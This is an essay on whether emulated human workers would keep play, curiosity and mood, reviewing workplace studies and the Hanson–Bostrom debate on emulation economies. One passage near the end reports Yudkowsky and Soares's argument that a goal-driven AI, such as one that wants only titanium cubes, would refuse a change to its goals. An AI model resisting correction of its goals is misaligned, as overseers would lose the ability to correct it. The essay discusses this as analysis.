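The best evidence from a real job comes from British Telecom, where Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2022), in *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, asked telesales workers every week for six months how happy they had felt. They then matched 1,157 workers' answers with their sales records.

Good sales can make people happy, so a simple correlation would not show which caused which. Bellet and colleagues therefore used the weather at the company's 11 call centres around the country, some of which had a lot of glass and others almost no windows. Customers rang in from everywhere, so the weather outside a call centre was unrelated to who was calling it. Gloomy weather lowered both happiness and sales in the buildings with many windows, but had no clear effect on either in those with few. From this, the team estimated that one extra point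 of happiness on a scale from 0 to 10 raised weekly sales by about 12 percent, or three sales on top of the usual 25.

That figure is an extrapolation. A typical increase in the bad weather workers could see lowered their happiness by 0.2 points and their sales by about 2.5 percent, and the researchers scaled this up to a full point. The true effect of a full point could plausibly be anywhere from one to six extra sales a week. Comparing each worker's happier weeks with their less happy ones gives a much smaller difference, about 1.4 percent per point. Bellet and colleagues think this comparison understates the effect, partly because busy weeks produce more sales but also wear people out. An earlier version of the paper (Bellet, De Neve and Ward, 2020) found that workers were less happy in weeks when they answered more calls. But the larger estimate is right only if visible bad weather affects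 sales through mood alone.

Happier workers sold more almost entirely because they turned more of their calls into sales. They also took slightly more calls, about 5.3 an hour instead of 5, but this added little to sales, and they did not work longer hours or take shorter breaks. The gain was largest when workers were persuading existing customers to renew or upgrade a contract, and close to zero when they were taking orders, although the estimates for each type of sale are imprecise. Mood also mattered most in weeks when customers across the country were least satisfied. A cheerful worker probably handles an angry caller better, or finds it less of a strain to sound friendly.

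Coviello, Deserranno and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of mood and worker incentives on workplace productivity*, found the opposite result at nine American call centres belonging to one retailer. Most of the workers answered questions, handled complaints and processed returns for a fixed hourly wage. They could report their mood each day on a five-point scale from "frustrated" to "unstoppable". The researchers used rain and the local sports team's win or loss the day before as outside influences on mood.

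A one-point improvement in mood reduced the number of calls a worker answered by about 1.1 an hour, or 15 percent, because workers spent more time off the phone and unavailable. Calls did not get longer, and customer satisfaction did not change. The estimate of 1.1 calls is scaled up from a small difference, since workers answered only about 0.05 more calls an hour on rainy days.

Coviello and colleagues suggest two explanations. People in a good mood may chat more with colleagues, which doesn't reduce their pay if it is fixed. Or they may worry less about losing their jobs, and on a fixed wage that worry may be their main reason to work hard. The second explanation has some support, because good moods reduced calls only among people who had been there for less than about 13 months, who probably had most reason to fear dismissal. The effect was also weaker, and perhaps reversed, among workers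 who earned much of their pay from commission.

Most of the British workers could earn a large bonus, but this difference in pay may not explain why the two studies' results differ. In the 2020 version of the British paper, bad weather seemed to reduce sales more among workers without the large bonus, whereas the American theory predicts that gloom should have made them work harder. The type of output may matter more. Sales depend on how well a worker talks to customers, while the number of calls answered depends mostly on whether the worker is at the phone. The American workers could also pause the system when they wanted, and the British workers had little such freedom.

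A good mood can raise output in a narrow job if pay rewards effort, and lower it if the worker is free to slack off. In a social job, it can help even if the worker doesn't work more hours.

In most models, mood carries information from recent events into the next decision. None of these experiments tests that function, because comedy clips, weather and football results contain no information about sums or customers. The experiments show that workers are more productive in some moods than in others, not that they benefit from moods that rise and fall. An employer who could choose workers' moods, as Bostrom imagines, might keep sales staff in a good mood permanently.

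### Monotony, errors and breaks

Some people are happy to do the same thing all day. In 1913 the psychologist Hugo Münsterberg described a woman who had wrapped light bulbs in tissue paper for 12 years, about 13,000 a day, and said she found the work interesting. Patricia Smith (1955) studied 72 women who sewed in a knitwear factory and found that those who were easily bored by repetition tended to be younger, more restless in their daily habits and less content with their lives outside work. An employer choosing whom to copy could look for people like Münsterberg's bulb wrapper, so the average person's boredom may be a poor guide to how emulations would react to dull jobs.

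People who can tolerate a dull task may still not do it well for hours. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps for two hours, and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than 25 percent in each half hour after that. People who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests did not get worse.

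A mid-session telephone call asking the volunteer to do even better also restored performance for a while. Encouragement should not have helped so much if the volunteers had simply been exhausted. Robert Kurzban and colleagues (2013) proposed that boredom and mental effort feel unpleasant because they signal that the mind could be doing something more valuable. On this view, boredom helps balance exploitation against exploration, but is a nuisance in a job where the worker has nothing better to switch to. Other psychologists argue that watching for rare signals is hard work and does use up some mental resource.

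Philip Tucker and colleagues (2003) found that workers at a car plant were about twice as likely to have an accident in the last half hour before a break as in the first half hour after one. But when Patricia Albulescu and colleagues (2022) combined experiments on breaks of up to ten minutes, they found that the breaks reduced tiredness but did not significantly improve performance overall. Routine clerical work benefited more than mentally demanding work, which may need longer breaks.

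Rotating people between jobs might relieve boredom without reducing working time. A meta-analysis by Christine Mlekus and Günter Maier (2021) found that job rotation was associated with higher job satisfaction and productivity, but much of this evidence is correlational, and well-run firms may be more likely to rotate their staff.

Variety can also help people learn, which would be useful even to a worker who never got bored. Sriram Narayanan and colleagues (2009) followed 88 programmers through 5,711 software maintenance tasks. Specialising in one part of the software made them more productive, and those who also had some experience of other parts did better still, but too much variety slowed their learning. Apparently, what the programmers learned in one part of the software helped them in another.

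### Where curiosity helps

Curiosity seems to help people learn a job more than it helps them do it. Murray Barrick and Michael Mount (1991) combined 117 studies of personality at work. One trait they examined was openness to experience, which includes curiosity, imagination and an interest in art and ideas. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, its correlation was about 0.25 with success in training but only 0.04 with performance on the job.

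Carl Thoresen and colleagues (2004) made the most direct comparison of stable and changing work, following 99 sales representatives at a pharmaceutical company who sold established products and 48 who were launching a new one. Openness predicted sales in the second group but not in the first, where conscientiousness and extraversion mattered more. Both groups had much the same job, so the difference probably comes from how much they still had to work out for themselves. But 48 people is a small sample, and openness is broader than curiosity. Timothy Judge and Cindy Zapata (2015) similarly found that, across many occupations, openness predicted performance better in jobs that called for innovation.

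Research on curiosity has concentrated on creative work, where it is most likely to help. Nandi and Watts (2025), in *Achievement Goal Orientation and Employee Creativity*, combined studies of what employees want to achieve at work. Creativity had a correlation of 0.29 with wanting to learn and develop new skills, a motive close to curiosity, and 0.19 with wanting to perform well compared with others. The first correlation means that differences in the wish to learn account for about 8 percent of the differences in creativity. Some of this link may arise because creative jobs can make people want to learn.

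Celik, Storme and colleagues (2016), in *Work-related curiosity positively predicts worker innovation*, found that curious workers had better innovation skills in a sample covering more than 150 jobs. But not every job requires innovation. A curious clerk might suggest improvements to a form without processing more forms than anyone else. *Personal correlates of creative performance* (2026) reviews 82 studies, but it also covers creative performance rather than how much people get done in routine jobs.

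Even the link between curiosity and creativity is somewhat uncertain. Gross, Zedelius and Schooler, in *Cultivating an understanding of curiosity as a seed for creativity*, found only a handful of studies that had tested it directly. Curiosity might help, for example, by making people more willing to use criticism. *Pliable guidance* followed T-shirt designers who posted drafts in an online workshop, and found that curiosity helped connect them with the people who commented on their work.

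Schutte and Malouff (2022), in *A meta-analytic investigation of the impact of curiosity-enhancing interventions*, combined 41 randomised trials and found that interventions can make people more curious. Researchers could learn more from an experiment than from another survey if they used such interventions on workers in both routine and changing jobs and then compared their output. The existing trials were designed to measure curiosity, not productivity.

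The review *Killing the cat?* (Lievens, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) also discusses the potential drawbacks of curiosity at work, and another review, *Curiosity in organizations* (Kashdan, Harrison and colleagues), considers its trade-offs. There is little direct evidence that curiosity reduces output in routine jobs, though it plausibly could.

Suppose a clerk who processes 100 forms a day spends one day looking for a better method, with a one in five chance of finding one that allows 5 extra forms a day. The average gain is one form a day, so it takes 100 working days to make up for the lost day. The search is therefore worthwhile if the forms stay the same for years, but not if they change completely every 50 days. A clerk who already knows the best method gains nothing by searching again.

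### Play that workers choose and games that managers impose

In the 1950s the sociologist Donald Roy took a factory job stamping out plastic shapes for twelve hours a day. He first made the time pass by turning the work into a game, rewarding himself for finishing a batch with a change of colour or shape. The other machine operators entertained themselves with jokes that they repeated at set times each day. Every morning, one of them stole a colleague's banana and ate it, over the same loud protests. When a quarrel stopped the joking for some days, Roy found the work much more tiring.

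The banana theft described in Roy's *Banana Time* (1959) was voluntary and repeated, and it was unnecessary, since the thief could have brought his own fruit. It may not meet Burghardt's fifth criterion for play, because the men were hardly relaxed. They may have played because they had too little else to occupy their minds, which may also be why laboratory bees roll balls. Roy's account suggests that play can make monotony bearable, but it doesn't show that play made the men stamp out more plastic.

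Managers who introduce games to make work fun get mixed results. Ethan Mollick and Nancy Rothbard tested a basketball-themed sales game in a field experiment called *Mandatory Fun*. The game improved the mood of salespeople who accepted it as a legitimate part of work and worsened the mood of those who didn't. People who dislike such games may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so this doesn't prove that consent caused the difference. But a game that an employee feels obliged to join fails Burghardt's second criterion, and there is no reason to expect it to have the same effects as play.

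*Fun at work, job engagement and burnout* (2025), a meta-analysis and narrative review, similarly distinguishes fun that organisations arrange from fun that employees create. It raises the possibility that fun can be either a resource that helps people cope or another demand on them. For example, an office quiz may well feel like extra work to someone with a deadline.

Employees can also make the job itself more playful, as Roy did with the coloured shapes. *From work meaningfulness to playful work design* proposes that people who find their work meaningful become more curious about it, that this curiosity leads them to make it more playful, and that managers can support this by giving them some independence. If so, play and curiosity may be hard to separate at work, as they are in the theory that animal play grew out of exploration.

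Research on play at work mostly measures engagement, burnout and mood. These matter to an employer whose staff might leave, but they are indirect evidence about output. A convincing test would give randomly chosen workers the freedom to play and compare their output with that of other workers over several months, both in repetitive jobs and in jobs whose tasks change.

### Strains that emulations might not share

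Some of the benefits in these studies come from relieving problems that an employer of emulations could avoid in other ways. Mackworth's volunteers missed the fewest signals in their first half hour. If an employer could replace a tired watcher with a fresh copy every half hour, rest breaks would add little. The banana joke Roy described may also add little, if joking helped mainly by keeping fatigue away.

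It is harder to judge whether good moods would make emulations more productive. Oswald and colleagues suggest that happy people do better partly because they spend less time worrying about the rest of their lives. An emulation copied at a carefree moment might have no such worries, so happiness might help it less. Among the British telesales staff, mood affected the output of generally happy workers about as much as that of generally unhappy ones. This counts against the idea that good moods helped mainly by relieving misery, even though the staff were an unhappy group who most often chose the saddest of the five faces in the weekly survey.

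Being able to quit also protects a human worker's good mood, even where that mood slightly lowers output. Coviello and colleagues warn firms against trying to make their staff miserable, even those on fixed wages, because they would leave to work for someone else. An emulation with no other employer to go to would lack this protection.

Other benefits have little to do with fatigue or the freedom to leave. A fresh copy would still have to calm an angry customer, and the first copy to sell a new drug would still have to find out what doctors wanted to know about it. We can't tell from human studies whether a worker could do such things equally well in a constant mood, because nobody has been able to hold a person in one mood for months and measure their work.

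## Arguments about whether emulated workers would keep these traits

Being able to copy and edit emulations would give employers powers that neither employers nor natural selection has had before. For example, they might be able to keep an emulation in one mood for months just by changing a setting. Hanson and Bostrom both expect fierce competition among emulations, but they disagree about how much we can learn about such a world from the history of play, curiosity and mood.

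### Whether the past gives any assurance

Bostrom's 2004 argument has three premises:

1. People play, joke and explore because these dispositions helped their ancestors survive and reproduce.
2. Whether a disposition helps depends on the surroundings, and an economy of copied minds would be unlike any in which people evolved.
3. In unregulated competition, the minds that can pay for the most copies of themselves become the most common.

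Bostrom concludes that the past usefulness of these dispositions gives us no assurance that they will last. He says we have no strong reason to assume either that they will survive or that they will disappear.

Bostrom describes two ways things could go wrong. In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the most successful minds do nonstop, repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". They may still be conscious, but they no longer play, joke or make friends. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", emulations stop doing their own arithmetic, then start buying language skills from suppliers, and later decisions about their personal lives. The suppliers build these modules to common standards so that they work together. Eventually there may be no whole mind left that could play or be curious.

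Bostrom himself raises the best objection to the outsourcing scenario. A mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit the module that makes decisions. The most efficient unit could then be about as complex as a human mind. Bostrom sees no compelling reason to be confident that it would be, because human minds may be the best design only for brains made of human nerve cells. The objection also doesn't rule out the other scenario, since a whole human mind could still spend all its time working.

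Playful minds could also become a smaller share of the population without dying out. Suppose two clans start with equal numbers. One spends part of its earnings on play and doubles every 40 days, while the other spends everything on copying and doubles every 30. After 360 days, the playful clan has grown 512-fold but makes up only 11 percent of the combined population. Bostrom would count even this as a disaster, because the other clan would have used up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives.

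The third premise requires minds to differ from each other. Emulations could check every copy against the original, so copying errors would be extremely rare, and play would not decay as an unused trait can in animals. It could go unexpressed, but only selection or editing would remove it. Bostrom thinks people already differ enough for selection to act on, because some people alive today would happily give up leisure to have more copies of themselves. Minds would also come to differ as they learned and matured.

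The premise also requires that nobody restrains the competition. Bostrom suggests that a government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep the traits we value. But he thinks only a government without outside rivals could keep this up, since regions without such a policy would outgrow those with one. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel likewise guesses that futures without reproductive competition would be unstable, because a single exponentially growing lineage would restart it.

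Schwitzgebel is more hopeful about what competition would favour, because evolution often rewards cooperation and selection between groups might favour loyalty and companionship. This is a reason to doubt that the winners would be joyless. But to show that they would play, one would also need to show that play makes minds better at cooperating or at something else that earns money.

### Play on subsistence wages

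Hanson tries to show this in *Play Will Persist*. His argument also has three premises:

1. Nearly all animals, and human foragers and farmers, lived near subsistence, and play was common among them.
2. Play uses so much energy and is so dangerous that it must bring large benefits.
3. Those benefits would still matter to emulations.

Hanson concludes that emulations would play nearly as much as people typically have.

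The first premise is a good answer to the claim that low wages alone would end play. A population can live near subsistence, close to the limit of its food supply, while many of its members eat well on most days. Chimpanzees do play less when fruit is scarce, and Hanson agrees that starving or depressed people stop playing, but an emulation that earned just enough to cover its energy and hardware would not be hungry.

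Hanson expects emulations to work perhaps 12 hours a day and to spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. Teams under pressure would swear, insult and tease each other, as stressed workers do now. He expects nearly all wages to fall to no more than about four times running costs, which could leave some room for leisure. An emulation that could earn twice its running costs by working full time could work half the time and still cover them. But a rival that worked full time and spent the surplus on extra copies would multiply faster, so emulations that played would be increasingly outnumbered unless play helped them earn more.

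The second premise, the argument from cost, can fail if play is a by-product or if its benefits belong to an earlier environment. Even if it holds, the third premise needs more support than Hanson gives it. He says play lets people practise the usual ways of doing things and discover new ones, show loyalty, build trust, learn to coordinate, establish status, and hint at things they would rather not say directly. Emulated teams could well need all of this, but they might get it in other ways. An employer who needs a practised worker can copy one. Bostrom suggests that auditors could verify a mind's qualities by inspecting it directly. Play would then be less useful for proving loyalty, and costly display would be a weaker separate reason for such traits to last.

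According to a survey that Hanson quotes, animals that play tend to have adequate or abundant food and to be generalists, whose way of life requires flexible behaviour. Hanson points out that humans are generalists too, and that they stay youthful and playful throughout their lives. This explains why the person scanned would be playful, but not why a clan that has processed payrolls for centuries of subjective time would earn more by staying playful.

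Hanson is confident mainly about the early period of the emulation economy, and says it is hard to offer much assurance about the indefinite future. The early period could be brief. Scott Alexander writes in *Book Review* (2016), his assessment of *The Age of Em*, that Hanson expects the whole era to last one or two calendar years, which would feel like millennia to emulations running a thousand times faster than humans. Anders Sandberg, in *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, also thinks the era might soon develop into something far more radical, perhaps one of Bostrom's scenarios. Hanson could therefore be right about the first emulations, and Bostrom's fears could still come true a year or two later.

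### Stimulants for emulations

Hanson accepts that engineers could make small "tweaks" to emulated brains, and Alexander builds his objection on this. Psychiatric drugs already change how well people concentrate and what they want. A simulated drug could be more precise, because it could act on one small region of the brain, and stronger, because there would be no body to harm. If it damaged a mind, the owner could reload a saved copy. Researchers could also run randomised trials on thousands of copies of the same person.

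Alexander concludes that employers would keep all workers on something like a permanent stimulant. An emulation that started to think about philosophy while drafting a contract would get a larger dose rather than lose its job. Employers might also control their workers' reward centres so that the workers never wanted to think about anything except the task in front of them.

Hanson says that emulations might suppress their sexuality with tweaks, because sex takes time and attention and they would not need it to reproduce. This makes it harder for him to argue that play would survive because it is old and widespread, since sexual desire is too. He could reasonably reply that sex would have lost its main function and play would not, but his case would then depend entirely on whether play's functions would survive.

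In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that Alexander underrates how well human minds already work. He argues that the parts of our minds evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and adapt them than to throw them out. As examples, he says that workers who take breaks are more productive, whatever their motivation, and that wandering minds notice hidden problems and opportunities. He adds that people who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to those who also build relationships with colleagues.

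These examples are less convincing for some emulated jobs than for human ones. The evidence for short breaks is mixed even among humans, and an employer could replace a tired emulation with a fresh copy. A wandering mind may find a flaw in a new product, but it is unlikely to find anything new in a form it has already processed thousands of times. Skill at office politics may win a worker promotion at a colleague's expense without making the firm any richer, whereas skill at helping colleagues work together benefits the employer too.

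A reader who commented on Hanson's reply pointed out that a useful edit could spread very quickly. If one altered emulation did the same work with 10 percent less processing power, companies would have no reason to use any other, and its copies could take over an industry. Natural selection would need dozens of generations to spread a change with a similar advantage, but employers could spread it as fast as they could copy the better worker.

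All of this depends on how easy brains are to edit. Hanson assumes that they will stay too poorly understood for more than a limited set of tweaks. *Book review* (2016), on the Bayesian Investor blog, counts this among his most uncertain assumptions. Hanson expects emulations to lose some of their inclination towards things like art, sex and parenting, but not the underlying capacities. He also expects the features that we share with most mammals, and those that support social life, to last longest. Play fits both descriptions. But an employer could get more hours of work by weakening a worker's urge to play, even if the capacity remained.

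### Which mood an owner would choose

*Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom, 2014), an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, applies similar reasoning to mood. Bostrom assumes that owners could adjust an emulation's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, and that they would want the highest return on their investment. If so, emulations would have whatever mood made them most productive, and we could not work out how they would feel by imagining ourselves in their place. Bostrom argues that nobody knows which mood would be most productive.

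Most people describe themselves as fairly happy, with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 in one worldwide survey. Bostrom thinks this is weak evidence that moderate happiness makes human minds work well, because happiness may have evolved partly for show. Cheerful people seem healthy, well liked and confident about the future, so cheerfulness could have made our ancestors more popular. If so, people might be more cheerful than their work requires. Bostrom suggests that happy workers might be too fond of creative leaps, and that an anxious determination to avoid mistakes might be best for most jobs. But he allows that joyful eagerness might be best, in which case the emulation economy could be close to paradise.

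Hanson is more optimistic because productive people are happier. But success makes people happy, so this does not show that happiness made them productive. In experiments that changed workers' moods, better moods raised output in some jobs and lowered it in others. Bostrom therefore seems right that we do not know, especially since an emulation could spend years in a mood that human workers have for an afternoon.

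His choice between cheerful and anxious leaves out the option of letting the mood vary. In most models of why moods evolved, an animal benefits because its mood changes with its recent experience. A salesperson who was always cheerful might respond to twenty refusals in a row as if nothing had happened. That would help if the refusals were bad luck, but not if customers had stopped wanting the product. The owner might do best to let mood vary in some workers and fix it in others, or to use a separate program to detect changes in demand.

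Bostrom's conclusion does not depend much on who owns the emulations. Self-ownership would protect workers from a cruel employer, but a clan that controlled its own minds would still have to compete with other clans. If it chose to be happy at the expense of some output, it would earn less than a clan that chose the most productive mood, and could afford fewer copies.

### Why evolution has not already removed play

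An employer who wants to edit out play has to consider why natural selection did not remove it. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) test drugs and other proposed enhancements of biological humans by asking why evolution has not already produced the same improvement. They accept three kinds of answer: the trade-offs have changed since we evolved, we want something other than reproductive success, or evolution could not produce the design. If none applies, they expect the change to fail or backfire.

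Concentration is one example of a changed trade-off. Our ancestors had to notice predators and enemies at the edge of their attention, and had little need to shut out distractions. Desk workers do need to shut them out, so a drug that improves concentration may help people now even though humans didn't evolve the same ability. The trade-offs could also be different for an emulation, which would have no predators to escape from and might already know its job.

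But play would also have fewer disadvantages for emulated workers. Virtual wrestling carries no risk of broken bones or attacks by predators, so the main drawback left would be the time it takes. These changes therefore justify removing play only where its benefits have shrunk more than its drawbacks.

The second answer depends on what the editor wants. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that anxiety, boredom and sadness may have been essential to our ancestors' reproduction, although we might be better off with less of them. An employer may also have little use for traits that evolution favored. Boredom may have helped our ancestors by making them give up unrewarding tasks, but an employer may want a worker to continue. Musical and artistic talent helped people attract mates, and if some kinds of play did the same, an employer could do without them.

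Bostrom and Sandberg add that if a change would have reduced our ancestors' reproductive success, the editor should be able to say how and be willing to accept that effect. An employer could accept that unplayful workers would be worse at attracting mates, but might object if they were worse at working with each other.

The human appendix illustrates the third answer. Bostrom and Sandberg think our ancestors would have been better off without it, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become inflamed. Evolution may have been unable to get rid of the appendix because shrinking it step by step would have raised that risk at first, whereas a surgeon can remove it all at once.

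There is little sign that play persisted for a similar reason. Many groups of animals have reduced or lost play, so evolution can evidently produce less playful animals. But no animals have evolved a way for their young to inherit everything the parents learned. An owner who copies a trained adult emulation gets a worker that already knows everything the adult learned. If play in some species is only a way to learn skills, copying could make it unnecessary.

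The test gives no single answer about play, because biologists disagree about its functions. If play is mostly practice for adult skills, an employer could probably remove it from an experienced worker. If it maintains trust between adults or prepares them for the unexpected, removing it could do harm. When plausible explanations conflict, Bostrom and Sandberg recommend weighing their probabilities, then either taking the risk, finding out more or leaving the trait alone. They are also wary of drugs that let people sleep less, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions.

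An owner of emulations would have less reason to be cautious than a doctor. If an edit went wrong, the owner could go back to a saved copy, and a trial on emulations running at a thousand times human speed could cover ten years of experience in less than four days. Bostrom and Sandberg agree that well-designed trials are the more obvious way to find out whether a change works. But a trial can only test how workers handle events that its designers thought to include. If play prepares minds for events nobody foresees, unplayful workers might pass every trial and then fail when such an event occurred.

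### Curiosity without delight

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI could be disastrous for humanity, argue in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* that such an AI would not need to feel curious. They argue that curiosity is useful because it leads a mind to information that improves later decisions, and that a mind can also find this information by estimating its value, without enjoying the search. They conclude that an AI without curiosity would have no reason to add it, and that a curious AI might replace the feeling with a more efficient calculation.

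One objection is that people often can't tell in advance what will be useful. Someone who digs at an odd patch of soil out of curiosity might find buried treasure that no simple calculation would have predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a mind could learn from past cases which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating. It might always look into a strange squawk from the bathroom, but check discoloured soil only when this took little effort. They add that human curiosity is badly matched to modern knowledge. Students often find the mathematics of lightning dull, although it is far more useful than stories about Thor.

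They make the same argument about boredom. An AI that wanted to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake could use up a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, and then eat the best one forever. It would have explored as much as its goal required, without needing boredom to make it try new things or novelty to keep it going.

The claim that a mind can look for information without enjoying it applies to emulations as much as to AI. But Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about minds that need not resemble ours, and part of their argument is that a mind without a taste for novelty would not adopt one. That part does not apply to emulations, which would have the taste from the beginning.

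Their reasoning about goals suggests that an emulation would want to keep its curiosity. They imagine an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes, and argue that it would refuse to become an AI that seeks happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. Many people value discovery for its own sake, and copies of such people would have a similar reason to refuse an edit that made them indifferent to it. The pressure to give up curiosity would have to come from an owner, or from competition with clans that had accepted the edit.

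A human mind may also be too limited to replace curiosity with calculation. In the simulations by Sorg and colleagues, a reward for novelty helped only agents with limited planning or memory. Emulations would have human foresight and memory, so they might need curiosity even though a superintelligence could do without it. But a separate program could calculate what was worth investigating and direct the emulation to it, much as Bostrom's outsourcers buy arithmetic instead of doing it themselves.

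Curiosity also improves people's memory, so an emulation that looked things up only because it was told to might learn less from what it found. To fix this, engineers would have to change how its memory worked as well. Hanson told Horgan that emulations would inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans. If the code is as tangled as that phrase suggests, it may be much easier to build an AI without curiosity than to remove curiosity from a copied person.

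### Where the two sides differ

Hanson and Bostrom both think that play was useful to our ancestors, that unregulated copying would push wages down, and that nobody can promise much about the distant future. They disagree about what to expect without better evidence. Hanson expects play to continue because he sees no good specific reason for it to disappear. Bostrom thinks copying and editing would change conditions so much that play's long history is little guide to whether it would survive.

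Hanson and Alexander also disagree about how much giving up play would reduce an emulation's hourly output. Suppose an emulation spends one hour in ten on play and produces 100 units of work in each of the other nine, for a total of 900. A copy that works all ten hours produces more in total if it averages more than 90 units an hour. Hanson's argument therefore requires that losing play would reduce hourly output by more than a tenth, whereas Alexander expects the more focused worker to win. No study of human workers has measured this loss.

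They also disagree about substitutes for play. If half an hour of drill, or of inspection by an auditor, brought the same benefits as an hour of play, the emulation could work for nine and a half hours and produce 950 units. Play would then be at a disadvantage even if Hanson were right that all its functions still mattered. His argument also requires that nothing else would serve those functions as efficiently, and he doesn't argue for this.

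Another disputed premise is that employers could remove play without damaging anything else. If an edit also made workers less interested in their colleagues, hourly output might fall below 90 units even if play itself had been useless. Employers could avoid this problem by scanning people who already cared little for play, which would require no understanding of the brain, but they would still have to find people who were otherwise just as good at the job.

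Whether emulated workers would keep these traits probably depends on the job, and the two sides have different jobs in mind. Hanson's example of a worker whom employers would want to copy almost unchanged is Alexander himself, a full-time psychiatrist who also writes long essays on many subjects. Alexander's example is an emulation that drafts contracts. Each could be right about his own example, in which case the survival of play across the economy would depend on how much work was like writing essays and how much was like drafting contracts.

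## Which functions would still pay for copied workers

Whether these traits survived would also depend on how employers chose which minds to copy. Natural selection works on animals that start life unskilled, carry new mutations, and must survive for months or years before they reproduce. A copied worker would start out skilled and free of new mutations, and might exist for only one afternoon.

### How selection among copies would work

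Hanson expects employers to train a few emulations at great expense and then copy the best of them. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans*, he says the wage for a job would have to cover the hardware, each trained copy's share of the training cost, and whatever it took to get two productive emulations to compete for the work.

Suppose a firm trains 100 candidates for 20 years each and makes a million copies of the best one. The 2,000 years of training add less than a day's running cost to each copy. If each copy works for 10 years, together they do 5,000 years of work for every year of training. Trainees could therefore play a great deal, and play would still take up almost none of the economy's time.

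Employers who copy only the best trainee also benefit when trainees differ. If the output of 1,000 trainees averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 10, the best will produce about 132. With the same average and a standard deviation of 20, the best will produce about 165. Hanson therefore expects employers to want a lot of variation among trainees but little among workers. Play and curiosity may help if they lead trainees to try different approaches, even if most of these fail.

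Because copying errors would be so rare, emulations would escape most of the slow decay that relaxed selection causes in animals. Bostrom notes that unplanned variants could still arise when engineers enhance minds or combine parts of different ones. Hanson expects experience to make emulations too inflexible to compete after a subjective century or more, but an owner could then start again from an archived copy.

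That leaves suppression, as when a copy's task ends before it has had time to play, and deliberate removal. Buyers could remove a trait without editing by copying people who already have little of it. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), asks why buyers would not copy the most "robot-like" humans, who work hard, have little personal life and never complain. If one person in a million combined this temperament with outstanding skill, there would be about 8,000 candidates, several times the 1,000 clans that Hanson expects to earn most of the wages. But outstanding skill may require some of the curiosity or sociability that such people lack.

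Even if playful workers were removed, they could return as soon as employers wanted them, as long as someone had kept an archived copy of one.

Hanson calls a copy that an emulation makes for a short task a "spur", and expects spurs to do most of the work. An emulation that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs 24 hours of computing, whereas a spur that ends with the working day needs only eight. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests saving a worker's state regularly, finding the moment when it was most productive, and starting every short task from that saved state. He thinks this could raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour, because the copy would never be tired, distracted or bored.

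Leisure takes up very little of an emulated worker's total time if it happens before copying. Hanson describes a plumber who splits into 1,000 copies every day. Each copy does a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. After 20 years, the plumber remembers working only two hours a day, although about 99 percent of the plumber's total time has gone into work. An extra hour of play before the split would be worthwhile if it raised the copies' output by just 0.05 percent. But if the owner can use the same saved state for years, the plumber may need only one good morning of play instead of play every day.

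Employers could also select workers much faster than nature does. Shulman imagines firms building each generation of workers from the best performers among thousands or millions of copies and deleting the rest. If output typically varied by 10 percent from copy to copy, a firm could reliably detect a 1 percent difference between two versions by testing about 1,600 copies of each.

A copy that ends after an hour leaves no descendants, and honeybee scouts rarely leave any either. The copy's traits matter only if they affect whether buyers or its clan order more copies of the mind it came from.

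### What each function would be worth

The table below covers eight possible functions of play, curiosity and emotion, on the assumption that buyers can copy minds but can hardly edit them. The entries are inferences from evidence on animals and human workers, since nobody can yet observe a copied worker.

| Function | In a stable, narrow job | In a changing job | While the original trains |
|---|---|---|---|
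| Practising skills | No, the copy already has them | Sometimes, if the job needs a new skill | Yes, unless drill works better |
| Training for surprises | Rarely for one copy, more often across many | Yes | Yes, and every copy benefits |
| Bonding | Little, if the team arrives with its bonds | Yes, if colleagues change | Yes, if the team trains together |
| Innovation | In a few copies at most | Yes | Yes, because buyers copy only the best result |
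| Gathering information | A little, less if copies share | Yes, unless methods change too fast to keep up | Yes |
| Alarm | Yes, at a fixed threshold, if mistakes are serious | Yes, with an adjustable threshold | Yes, to set the threshold |
| Mood as a forecast | No | Yes, if good and bad spells last | Only if training has such spells |
| Commitment | Yes, where contracts can't prevent cheating | Yes, for the same reason | Mainly so that buyers can test for it |

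Practice loses most of its value once the worker being copied knows the job. In Mallpress and Špinka's model, highly skilled animals usually did better without play. Play's main advantage in that model was safety, which emulations could get without play. A young gazelle can't safely rehearse an escape from a real cheetah, but a trainee emulation could practise the real task in virtual reality and restart from a saved copy after a disaster.

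Training for surprises could be worthwhile even in a job that seems stable. Suppose a serious fault occurs once in 10,000 working days. One worker would probably not encounter it in 20 years, but among 1,000 copies, somebody would encounter it about every ten working days. Training the original before copying it would help all of them. Play is only one way to provide this training. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional simulations they cannot tell from reality, and a firm could use these to stage accidents, though only the kinds it could foresee.

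Copying can also preserve bonds between workers. Hanson expects employers in large labour markets to copy whole teams, whose members start together, socialise mostly with each other and end or retire together. If a team became close during training, every copy of it would start out close. In more specialised work, colleagues would come and go at different times, so they would have to build trust with new people, and play might help.

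Hanson thinks innovation would matter less to the emulation economy than it does to ours, because growth would depend more on adding hardware and workers, but that it would still matter greatly. A clerk who finds a better way to process a form saves a little time, but a million copies using the same method save a million times as much. The discovery is more valuable because so many copies use it, but it doesn't take many workers to make it.

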